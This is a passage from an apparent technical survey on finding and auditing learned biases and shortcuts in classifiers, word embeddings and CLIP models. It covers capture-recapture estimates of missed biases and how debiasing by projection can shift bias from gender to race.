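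Shortcuts can also hide one another. In an experiment with eight artificial shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the predicted label because the other seven still pointed to the original answer. A test that counted changed labels found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test based on the margin found all eight.

Captions contain only what the captioning model detects or is prompted to describe. Alavi's prompt covers the background and any visible text or watermark, which are two of the shortcuts in the test images, so the results may overstate how well the procedure would find an unexpected shortcut. Language models given only class names have a similar limitation. They can propose associations that are common in text, but they can't detect that one hospital's scans carry a particular mark.

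Nobody knows what share of biases a search finds, because there is no complete list to compare its results with. Researchers can measure how many known or deliberately added biases the search recovers, as *AutoDebias* does, but these may be easier to find than the rest.

Two searches can also be combined to roughly estimate the total number of biases, as ecologists do to count animals. Suppose one search finds 20 biases and another finds 15, with 10 in common. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The searches found 25 different biases between them, so about five remain undiscovered. But searches that rely on the same models probably find the same obvious biases and miss the same obscure ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

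### Searching before and after projection

To look for side effects of projection, researchers could run the same search on the original embeddings and on the projected ones. They should then take every association they found in either search and measure it in both sets.

Checking only the associations found in the original embeddings could miss the side effects of projection. Suppose a search reports every cosine bias above 0.10, and the original embeddings have a gender bias of 0.20 and a religious bias of 0.09. If projection removes a third of the squared length and the two concepts are perpendicular, the gender bias falls to 0 and the religious bias rises to 0.11. Searches before and after projection would each find one bias, so the total would stay the same, and rechecking only the gender bias from the first search would show an improvement but miss the new religious bias.

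The final measurements should use new words or images. An association may be listed partly because chance raised its score, and it would then tend to look weaker on new data even without an edit. The audit also needs a control edit that removes the same share of the embeddings along an unrelated direction.

It is also important to compare scores, not just the number of significant results. Like the WEAT score, the p-values in Swinger and colleagues' rotation test would not change if an edit enlarged all the differences between vectors equally.

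For image-text models, most of these searches produce words or phrases. Researchers can embed them to obtain group directions and then calculate cosine bias before and after the edit. A search that uses CLIP to score keywords should use an unedited copy both times, since otherwise the edit would also change how keywords are scored. For concepts that neither search finds, the distance bound still limits the change in similarity.

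Swinger and colleagues did part of such an audit when they ran their search on the word2vec vectors after hard debiasing. The two most male name groups no longer had any significant associations, but a group in which 49% of the people were Black was still associated with "aggravated robbery" and "felonious assault". This group was 49% female. The original vectors had two groups with many Black people, one 89% female and the other 5% female. Removing gender seems to have made the groups depend less on gender and more on race. The published lists don't include scores for individual associations, so they don't show whether the link with crime became stronger.

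Hamidieh and colleagues compared the original CLIP with DebiasCLIP, which other researchers had debiased for gender by training additional inputs to the text encoder rather than by projection. Of the four models they tested, DebiasCLIP had the least gender bias and the most racial bias. They see this as a case of the whac-a-mole dilemma, but CLIP and DebiasCLIP also have different image encoders (ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16), which could explain part of the difference.

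Kim and colleagues repeated their keyword search after retraining classifiers with GroupDRO. "Man" disappeared from the keywords for blond hair, and the score of "seagull" for land birds fell from 3.10 to 1.85. But their comparison lists only keywords that scored above 1 before retraining, so it would not show a new bias.

Alavi's procedure looks for new biases by searching again after each round of retraining. In one run on Waterbirds with watermarks, the first search confirmed only the background as a bias. Retraining then reduced the classifier's reliance on the background, and the second search also found the watermark.
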